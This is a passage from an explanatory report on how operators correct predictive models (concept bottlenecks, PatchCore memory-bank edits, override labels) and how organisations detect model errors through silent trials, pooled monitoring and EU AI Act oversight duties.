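The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k in case n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. In the middle term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if the operator marked input i in case n and 0 if not. The derivative measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a small change in that input. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small, a common precaution in machine learning. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much the two added penalties count.

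In a logistic regression that predicts failure with probability p and has a weight w on how cold the morning is, the expression in square brackets equals (1 − 2p) × w. If p is 0.9 and w is 1.5, this is −1.2, and its square is 1.44. If training cuts the weight to 0.3 while other inputs keep p at 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.06. The weight on caliper heat has no such penalty, so it can stay high. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight, so marks on confident predictions have the most effect.

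On several datasets, Ross and colleagues found that this training produced models that performed much better when test conditions differed from training conditions, as they do at a new site. But the operator has to mark every input that carries the same information. If she marks only the outside temperature and the model also receives the temperature inside the turbine housing, it can learn the same false link from that reading.

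The penalty also requires a model with usable derivatives, which a decision tree lacks. A developer can get a similar effect by adding counterexamples to the training data. These are copies of the case that change the marked input but keep the right answer. If the pad was sound at −10°C, the copies might describe a sound pad at 0°C, 10°C and 20°C with all other readings unchanged. Training on these copies makes the model less likely to link the outcome to the cold.

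### Correcting a named concept

A concept bottleneck model first uses the inputs to estimate a few concepts that an operator would recognise, then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. The operator can therefore correct an estimate and see the prediction change.

Imagine a model that predicts gearbox failure from three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1:

| Concept | Model's estimate | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
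|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil too hot | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Abnormal vibration | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Contaminated oil | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | – | – | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.4** | **−1.0** |

The model turns a total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a total of 1.4 gives a failure risk of 80%. An engineer measures the vibration with a portable meter, finds it normal and changes that concept to 0, which lowers the predicted risk to 27%.

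The operator's correction has changed only one prediction so far. The model will make the same mistake about vibration again unless the developer saves her correction and uses it to retrain the stage that estimates concepts. Her correction is more precise training data than the label "this gearbox did not fail", because it identifies which part of the model was wrong.

The developer needs past cases with labelled concepts to build such a model, and few plants will have records of whether each vibration pattern was abnormal. The engineer also can't correct a concept that the model lacks, such as a cracked housing. If the developer trains both stages together, the "abnormal vibration" value may also carry other useful information, so setting it to 0 could make the prediction worse.

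### Editing the stored examples of normal items

Both of these methods need retraining before a correction affects later cases. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) propose a method for correcting factory inspection models without retraining. They point out that an ordinary correction in regulated manufacturing can take weeks or months, because quality engineers see the errors but only machine learning engineers can retrain the model.

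Their method builds on PatchCore, an existing detector that compares new products with normal ones. PatchCore divides each image into 784 small patches, and a neural network describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. The descriptions of patches from sound products form a memory bank. For a new product, the version used here measures the average distance from each patch to the nine most similar patches in the bank. The largest distance sets the product's score, and a high score triggers an alarm. A sound toothbrush with an unusual bristle pattern may trigger a false alarm because the bank contains nothing like it.

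An engineer who sees this false alarm labels the image "normal", and the software adds patches from it to the bank. Similar toothbrushes immediately get lower scores. The software adds only patches whose distance from those already stored exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold in advance at the median distance between the bank and normal patches from a set of images for review.

The researchers tested the method on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of object and surface. They corrected errors on 70% of the test images and measured performance on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 different splits. To simulate a new production line, they built the starting bank from only ten images of defect-free products. The table shows AUROC for five of the categories.

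| Category | Ten images | After corrections | Full training set, no corrections | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |

Corrections significantly improved the detectors for 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. In categories where the small bank had initially performed clearly worse than the full one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. But after 80 or 90 reviews, the detectors for capsules and screws were still far worse than those built from full training sets.

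Corrections were riskier when the bank was already large. They significantly lowered AUROC in four categories without the limit on similar patches, but in only one with it (grid, a woven surface, which fell by 0.031). AUROC on the reviewed images rose even in the categories that were getting worse, because the bank now contained patches from those same images. An engineer who watched only those images would have thought the corrections were working.

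The method is much better at stopping false alarms than at learning to catch defects it missed. When an engineer reports a missed defect, the software removes the five stored patches closest to the image's most unusual patch. On toothbrushes, correcting only false alarms produced the whole improvement, while correcting only missed defects slightly lowered AUROC. Using a separate bank of defect patches lowered AUROC more, by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws.

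The tests used a simulated engineer who always gave the right label and reviewed only images that the detector had got wrong. A real engineer would also have to review the correct alarms, and could find missed defects only by checking products that had passed. The review counts in the table are therefore lower than a real engineer's would be.

A wrong label could do serious damage early on, when the bank is small. The bank built from ten images holds only 78 patches, and labelling one defective product "normal" could add up to 784 more. Later products with the same defect might then pass. In a bank near its limit of 12,000 patches, the same mistake would affect only about 7% of the contents. Before any factory uses the method with a small bank, Abbas and colleagues therefore want a live trial to measure how often engineers make such mistakes. They also suggest letting an unsure engineer refer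 a case to someone else without changing the bank.

### Collecting feedback in process plants

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), identifies slow retraining as a main obstacle, since a complex model can take hours or days to retrain. An operator who corrects a forecast may therefore finish the shift before the model changes.

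The project's partners also concluded that operators need a good explanation before they can give useful feedback, and that giving feedback should take little effort. In one of their designs, a vibration analyst clears a false alert directly on the screen. The partners recommend showing operators how their feedback has changed the system. Healthcare workers who designed their own explanations in *The AI-DEC* (2024) asked for something similar, including one who wanted "a list of what was fixed".

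*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback system that researchers designed with operators who make paper pulp. The operators cook wood chips to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres, and try to keep the remaining amount, called the Kappa number, close to a target. An adjustment can take several hours to show its effect, so a forecast of the Kappa number would be valuable.

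The researchers interviewed five operators in the mill's control room, then held a design workshop and asked operators to evaluate prototypes. The mill had already tried an AI interface with a feedback feature, without success. The operators wanted exchanges to be short and direct, like those with a colleague but without the need for tact. One thought the system should answer a correction with a question or a suggestion of its own. Operators were much more willing to give feedback when they could see it make a difference. Interviews with five people can't show whether such features would produce better corrections, but they suggest why operators might stop using a feedback button that seems to do nothing.

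An operator's response can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose the model forecasts a Kappa number above the target, and the operator adjusts the cooking to bring it back down. If the software saved the forecast as an error and retrained the model on the result, the model could learn to predict good pulp from conditions that needed correcting. The record therefore has to include what the operator did in response.

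### Does giving feedback change what people think of the system?

Asking operators to correct a system may change their opinion of it. In a 2020 experiment, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people who gave feedback trusted a system less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether or not the system improved. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts.

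The same team explored the conflict in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). In the first of three experiments, 107 online workers checked 90 images for errors in face detections they thought came from an AI. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes around faces. The researchers told some participants in each group that the system would learn from their feedback, but it never changed, and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

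Participants who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues say the experiment showed that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in their tests. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the result does not independently confirm the earlier one. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

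The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple model predicted the subject of each passage and showed the five words that had most influenced the prediction. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among the 144 online workers in the first of these experiments or the 94 students in the second.

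The researchers suggest that subjectivity explains the contrast. A box either surrounds a face or does not, so people correcting boxes see one obvious mistake after another and may remember those mistakes. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like shaping the system to one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity alone. The text tasks also included explanations, which the face task hardly did, and the subject of each passage was a matter of fact.

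On average, participants thought the face detector became less accurate over three rounds and the text model became more accurate, although both stayed at 80%. Because such impressions can be wrong, a plant that wants to know whether corrections have improved its model should measure the model's accuracy and show operators the result.

### Why an override is a poor training label

The main objection to retraining the model on every override as if it were the right answer is that operators are often wrong. The operator in the earlier example overrides 40% of a system's wrong predictions and 5% of its correct ones. The table shows how accurate her overrides would be as labels over 1,000 yes/no cases.

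| System's accuracy | Overrides of wrong predictions | Overrides of correct predictions | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| 85% | 60 | 42.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 20 | 47.5 | 30% |

If the operator's habits stay the same, her overrides become worse training labels as the system improves. At 95% accuracy, most of them would teach the model a wrong answer. Her agreement is also unreliable, because at 85% accuracy she follows 90 wrong predictions. If the software treated these as confirmed, it would reinforce the model's errors.

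An operator may also override a prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An engineer may leave a brake pad alone because it is too windy to climb the turbine, or because a crew will replace the pad next week. If the developer labels these pads "will not fail", the model could learn that pads rarely fail in strong wind. In Allegheny County, a call screener objected to the use of a ten-year-old prison term. The objection was about what should count in a decision, and the old record may still help predict the outcome.

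A partial remedy is to ask operators two questions, "Do you think the pad will fail?" and "Will you send a crew?", and train the model only on the answer to the first. Corrections to concepts have a similar advantage, because a shortage of crews does not change whether the vibration is normal. Checking the outcome is better still where possible, and a site should check some predictions that operators followed as well as those they overrode.

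Operators may also disagree with each other. The EXPLAIN Project found that they may label similar situations differently depending on their experience. Its guidebook recommends combining several people's feedback, giving more weight to experienced operators' feedback, attaching confidence scores, and having experts review corrections. It gives no test results for any of these methods.

The developer should get more reliable feedback by accepting an override only when two operators make it independently. If both operators have the habits described above, then at 85% accuracy they would agree to override 24 wrong predictions and about two correct ones. Of the accepted overrides, 92% would then be right, up from 59%, but the developer would learn of only 24 errors instead of 60. Two operators at the same site probably also share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

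Giving more weight to experienced operators' corrections is harder to justify as a general rule, because results from the mammogram and heart-sound experiments differed on whether experience helps people resist wrong advice. A site could compare its operators' past corrections with known outcomes before deciding whose corrections should count for more.

Developers can also limit how far any one person's views change the model. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people to improve two models during training by moving points on a map of how each model grouped its data. A setting controlled how much weight these changes had relative to the ordinary training penalty. The changes improved performance, but the researchers saw a risk of building personal biases into the model. They recommend checking the changes against performance on validation data.

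Testing on separate cases is the best supported of these safeguards, although the evidence comes from a simulation. Abbas and colleagues set aside images that nobody corrected, and without them would not have discovered that corrections were harming some categories. The test cases need their own reliable labels, from inspections or confirmed outcomes. If the same operators correct the model and label the test cases, a mistake they all make will look like an improvement.

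## How can an organisation introduce a system so that its errors are found early?

Operators often don't notice when a model is wrong. An organisation can look for errors itself, first in a silent trial before staff see any predictions, and later by checking every case together. It also needs to find out early whether staff are using the system at all.

### What a silent trial measures

During a silent trial, analysts compare the hidden predictions with the outcomes as they come in. Nobody has acted on the predictions, so they cannot have changed the outcomes, and this makes accuracy easier to measure than it will be after launch.

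*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard process at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, which includes a silent trial. Such a trial can expose errors in timing. For example, a nurse may take a child's temperature at 8:00 and enter it at 8:40. If a developer tests the model on past records and goes by the time of measurement, a prediction for 8:15 will use that temperature, even though it would not yet be in the system at 8:15 in live use.

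A silent trial can also test whether the displayed risks are calibrated for the site, both overall and for the patient groups that the records identify. The Toronto team can compare results by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, but not by race, because the hospital's records do not include it.

The trial also shows how many alerts staff would have to handle. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 930 cases over ten months. A low alert threshold catches 75% of the true cases and produces about 49 alerts a month. A higher threshold produces about seven a month but catches only 19%. If each alert needs a specialist and the specialists have time for only seven a month, the low threshold will not help the other 42 patients flagged each month.

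Yan and colleagues set the length of a trial by how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a site needs about 61 cases of the event (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1²). A ward where 2% of patients develop the condition would need about 3,100 patients. If brake pads fail once a month, collecting 61 failures would take five years. A shorter silent trial can therefore test the inputs and the number of warnings, but it can provide little evidence about missed failures.

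### Silent trials in London and Manchester

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, tested a model that predicts whether a heart patient will stay for more than three days. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was right 88% of the time on past cases. It then ran silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024 and was right 77.6% of the time.

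In live use, the model made about 236 wrong predictions instead of the 126 expected from the earlier test. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, although Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the test. The published figures also imply that just over 60% of the admissions were long stays, so someone who always predicted a long stay would have been right that often. The model had learned from this hospital's own records, so a system can do noticeably worse in live use even without moving to a new site.

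A silent trial in Manchester helped staff decide how to set up software that looks for 124 possible findings on a chest X-ray. Each site must choose which findings should move an X-ray up the queue for reporting. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software ran silently in June and July 2024 on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors requested. Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had lung cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% had a cancer visible on the X-ray. To measure sensitivity, they used older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

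| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Share of X-rays prioritised | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prioritised X-rays per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 12 |
| 32 chosen after expert review | 21.6% | 95.9% | 79.1% | 23 |
| All 41 considered clinically significant | 37.9% | 97.3% | 62.7% | 39 |

The researchers preferred the set of 32. Compared with the set of 18, it would catch about seven more of the estimated 138 cancers and prioritise about 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, or roughly 210 for each extra cancer. Using all 41 would catch about two more cancers, but would prioritise more than 1,100 extra X-rays for each one.

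These sensitivities are probably too high for lung cancer in general, because the researchers included a cancer only if the original report had noted an abnormality. They also chose the findings and measured the results on the same X-rays, and some of them worked for the companies that supplied the software. If only 0.5% of the patients had a visible cancer, rather than the assumed 1%, radiologists would have to read about 45 prioritised X-rays per cancer with the set of 32, instead of 23.

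Bramley and colleagues point out that the silent trial carried no risk of automation bias, since nobody saw the output. This also meant that the trial could not measure that bias. Once the system is live, a radiologist might read an X-ray less carefully because the software gave it no priority, and a longer silent trial would not reveal this.

### A small pilot with a record of overrides

In the pilot that follows, the organisation should record what operators do with the predictions. Published studies rarely report this. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often staff overrode alerts (12% to 38%) and six that reported how often they used the system (45% to 89% of eligible cases).

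An override rate does not show whether the overrides were right, so Poursoltan and colleagues recommend investigating disagreements before blaming either side. They cite a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted information from hospital records to measure quality of care. The AI was right in nearly half of their disagreements.

Recorded reasons can reveal a fault before any outcomes are known. If engineers choose "wrong sensor reading" twice in one week and 15 times in the next, someone should check the sensors straight away. A short list of reasons makes them easy to count, and a free-text box lets engineers describe faults that nobody expected.

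A pilot has to test the function that staff will later use. At Great Ormond Street, clinicians tried out, on 25 intensive care cases, a tool that showed them similar past patients. Their average rating of its usefulness was 4.23 out of 10 at first and 4.41 two weeks later, a small difference given how widely the ratings varied. The pilot did not test the length-of-stay predictions, so it does not show how staff would respond to them.

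Pilots can also end before producing enough evidence. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* describes a launch in which technical problems kept early use low, so the researchers learned little about the tool's usefulness in that period. It is safer to end a pilot after a set number of cases than after a set number of weeks.

### Why pooled cases reveal a decline that operators miss

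Suppose that 30 operators each handle 20 cases a month and the system's error rate rises from 10% to 16%. An operator who learns every outcome would see, on average, about three errors a month instead of two, which is well within normal variation. The table compares what one operator and a central monitor could notice if each raised an alarm when errors were about two standard deviations above normal.

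| | One operator | All 30 operators together |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 20 | 600 |
| Expected errors before the decline | 2 | 60 |
| Expected errors after the decline | 3.2 | 96 |
| Errors needed for an alarm | 5 | 75 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | 4% | 3% |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month of the decline | 21% | 99% |

Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only a few cases. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% on one ward with 60 of the 600 cases, the total rises only from about 60 errors to about 72, and the central monitor has less than a 40% chance of raising an alarm. The same rule applied to that ward alone would have about a 98% chance of raising one. An organisation should therefore check both the total and the main subgroups, although each extra check adds false alarms.

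Error counts need outcomes, which may arrive late, but analysts can check inputs straight away. The Toronto team measures missing and out-of-range values, and each night it compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from development. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

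The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a field was empty in 5% of the development cases and is empty in 30% of recent ones, the divergence is about 0.085. That looks small for such a large change, so analysts need to know how much it normally varies from month to month.

A monthly average is also slow to show a sudden fault. If a field that is normally empty 5% of the time fails completely, the monthly figure rises only to about 8% after one day and 27% after a week. A daily count would show 100% on the first day. A check like this might have exposed the Allegheny fault, which replaced real values with zeros, long before anyone recalculated the scores.

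After launch, accuracy becomes harder to interpret because staff act on the predictions. An organisation can get round this by introducing the system on different wards at different times and comparing outcomes between wards that have it and wards that do not yet, as Poursoltan and colleagues describe. It can also compare patients whose risk scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold, since they should be similar apart from the alert.

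### When to pause the system or go back

If a team agrees before launch how it will respond to poor performance, it will not have to argue about this while a fault is affecting patients. Yan and colleagues suggest that clinicians set minimum values for measures such as sensitivity and the share of alarms that are true, and change the model if performance falls below them. Poursoltan and colleagues list further options, such as changing the alert threshold, limiting which patients the system covers, and suspending or removing the system.

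A failed data feed is a good reason to pause the system immediately, because staff can tell that the predictions are unreliable without waiting for outcomes. A rise in errors could be chance, so the organisation needs a numerical limit for when to pause, such as the 75 errors in the example above. Someone on each shift also needs the authority to pause the system, and staff need a procedure for working without it.

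Going back to the previous version helps only if the update caused the fault. It would probably not have stopped the false rain in ECMWF's forecasts, for example, because an earlier version of the model would have received the same altered soil moisture values. Going back also changes where the system makes errors, so the organisation needs to tell operators about it, as it would about an update.

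### Lessons from a wind farm and a wastewater plant

In the brake pad project, the monitoring team tests each screen before the operations engineers see it. Zytek and colleagues rebuilt the display with simpler software so that they could change it quickly in response to comments. They plan to collect one to three months of data after launch and compare the results with earlier periods that had the same length and similar conditions. They had no results when they wrote the paper.

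That comparison requires little work from busy engineers, but a count of failures could mislead them. If failures average one a month, a three-month period has about a 20% chance of containing no more than one, even if the system has no effect. A manager could easily mistake that low count for evidence that the system works.

Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, followed the introduction of a system that recommends chemical doses at a Finnish cardboard factory's wastewater plant. After a few months, the plant's two main operators used the system as one source of information among several and did not yet fully trust its recommendations.

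The operators had found several causes of wrong output, including dirty sensors, outdoor temperatures and the delay before added chemicals took effect. The system also did not account for planned process changes, so its recommendations became unreliable whenever the factory made one. In another case, incorrect network addresses, which a software update can introduce, had affected the recommended values. To trace such faults, the operators had to investigate and talk to people in other parts of the factory. Koskinen and colleagues warn that knowledge of these causes may stay in the operators' heads if nobody writes it down.

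Operators could accept a recommendation or reject it with a short reason, but they were not sure who read the reasons or what happened to them. They were willing to report errors and wanted more space to add their own observations. The factory could address this with little effort by assigning someone to read the reasons and reply. It could also enter planned maintenance into the system, so that the system can mark recommendations as unreliable during that time.

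### A heart test that many practices stopped using

An organisation that monitors only a system's accuracy can miss that staff have stopped using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI stethoscope in UK general practices. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and uses AI to look for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training and 109 to continue as usual.

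After 12 months, practices with the device had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no benefit. The device's 972 users carried out 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year. The practices with the device had more than 700,000 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of those patients could have been examined with it.

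After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34% of all the recordings. Kelshiker blamed the decline at some practices on extra steps and poor integration with patient records, according to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

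There is some evidence that the device works when doctors use it. Patients who had the test were 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. But doctors chose whom to test, so this comparison is no longer randomised, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The comparison also covered only about half of the tested patients, because the researchers could not link the records of the rest.

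A simple calculation suggests that 2.33 is too high. If testing really multiplied diagnoses by that much, and the two groups of practices were otherwise alike, then

overall ratio = 1 + 1.33 × (share of heart failure diagnoses that the tested patients would have had anyway)

The overall ratio could stay within the trial's upper limit of 1.02 only if that share were no more than about 1.5%. Tested patients made up nearly 2% of those registered, and they should have accounted for a larger share of the diagnoses, since the device was meant for people with symptoms. A smaller benefit is still plausible, because the confidence interval around 2.33 goes down to 1.28.

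Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes another study, in which an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary one. However, only 13 patients had the disease, and trained study staff, not family doctors, used the AI device.

Low use also makes errors harder to find. About two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to the British Heart Foundation, but a doctor who tests about one patient a month will see too few flags to learn this. A weekly count of tests at each practice would have shown the decline in use early enough to ask doctors about it.

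Better integration may help but is not always enough. Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, a US trial in which doctors received the AI's result through the patient record and nearly all used it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that prediction systems with neutral or mixed results often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response. In one of those trials, the system flagged many possible missing diagnoses, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts.

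### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (official text in European Commission, *Article 14*). The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system (summarised in BAUER GROUP, *Human Oversight*).

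According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, organisations that use such a system ("deployers" in the Act) have their own duty to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

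| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers and deployers must already support AI literacy among their staff, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

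### Can oversight rules shift the blame to operators?

Critics doubt that a rule can make people good at catching errors. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, calls human oversight an important but unreliable safeguard, and argues that oversight policies often fail both to prevent harm and to establish who is accountable. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems, and that the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice its failures. The post overstates its case by claiming that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, since the article mentions automation bias. But people find it much easier to know about automation bias than to resist it. In the trial described earlier, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong.

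The law may hold operators responsible for errors they had no means of detecting. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. Suppose that a nurse follows 20 predictions in a month in which the error rate has risen from 10% to 16%. An investigator could later point to the three she should have overridden, although she could not have known from what she saw that the system had got worse.

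Defenders of the Act can reply that it also places duties on the provider and the hospital. The provider must design the system so that the nurse can understand and override it, and the hospital must give her training and authority. A provider that hid a known weakness, or a hospital that punished overrides, would have failed in its duties. This answers part of the criticism, because an investigator can examine their conduct as well as the nurse's.

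No training would enable one nurse to see errors that are visible only across hundreds of cases. Article 14 refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and they do not all have to be at the bedside. A hospital could assign the nurse to judge individual predictions and a monitoring team to watch the error rate, and give the team authority to pause the system. Responsibility for a gradual decline in accuracy would then lie with the people who have the data to detect it.
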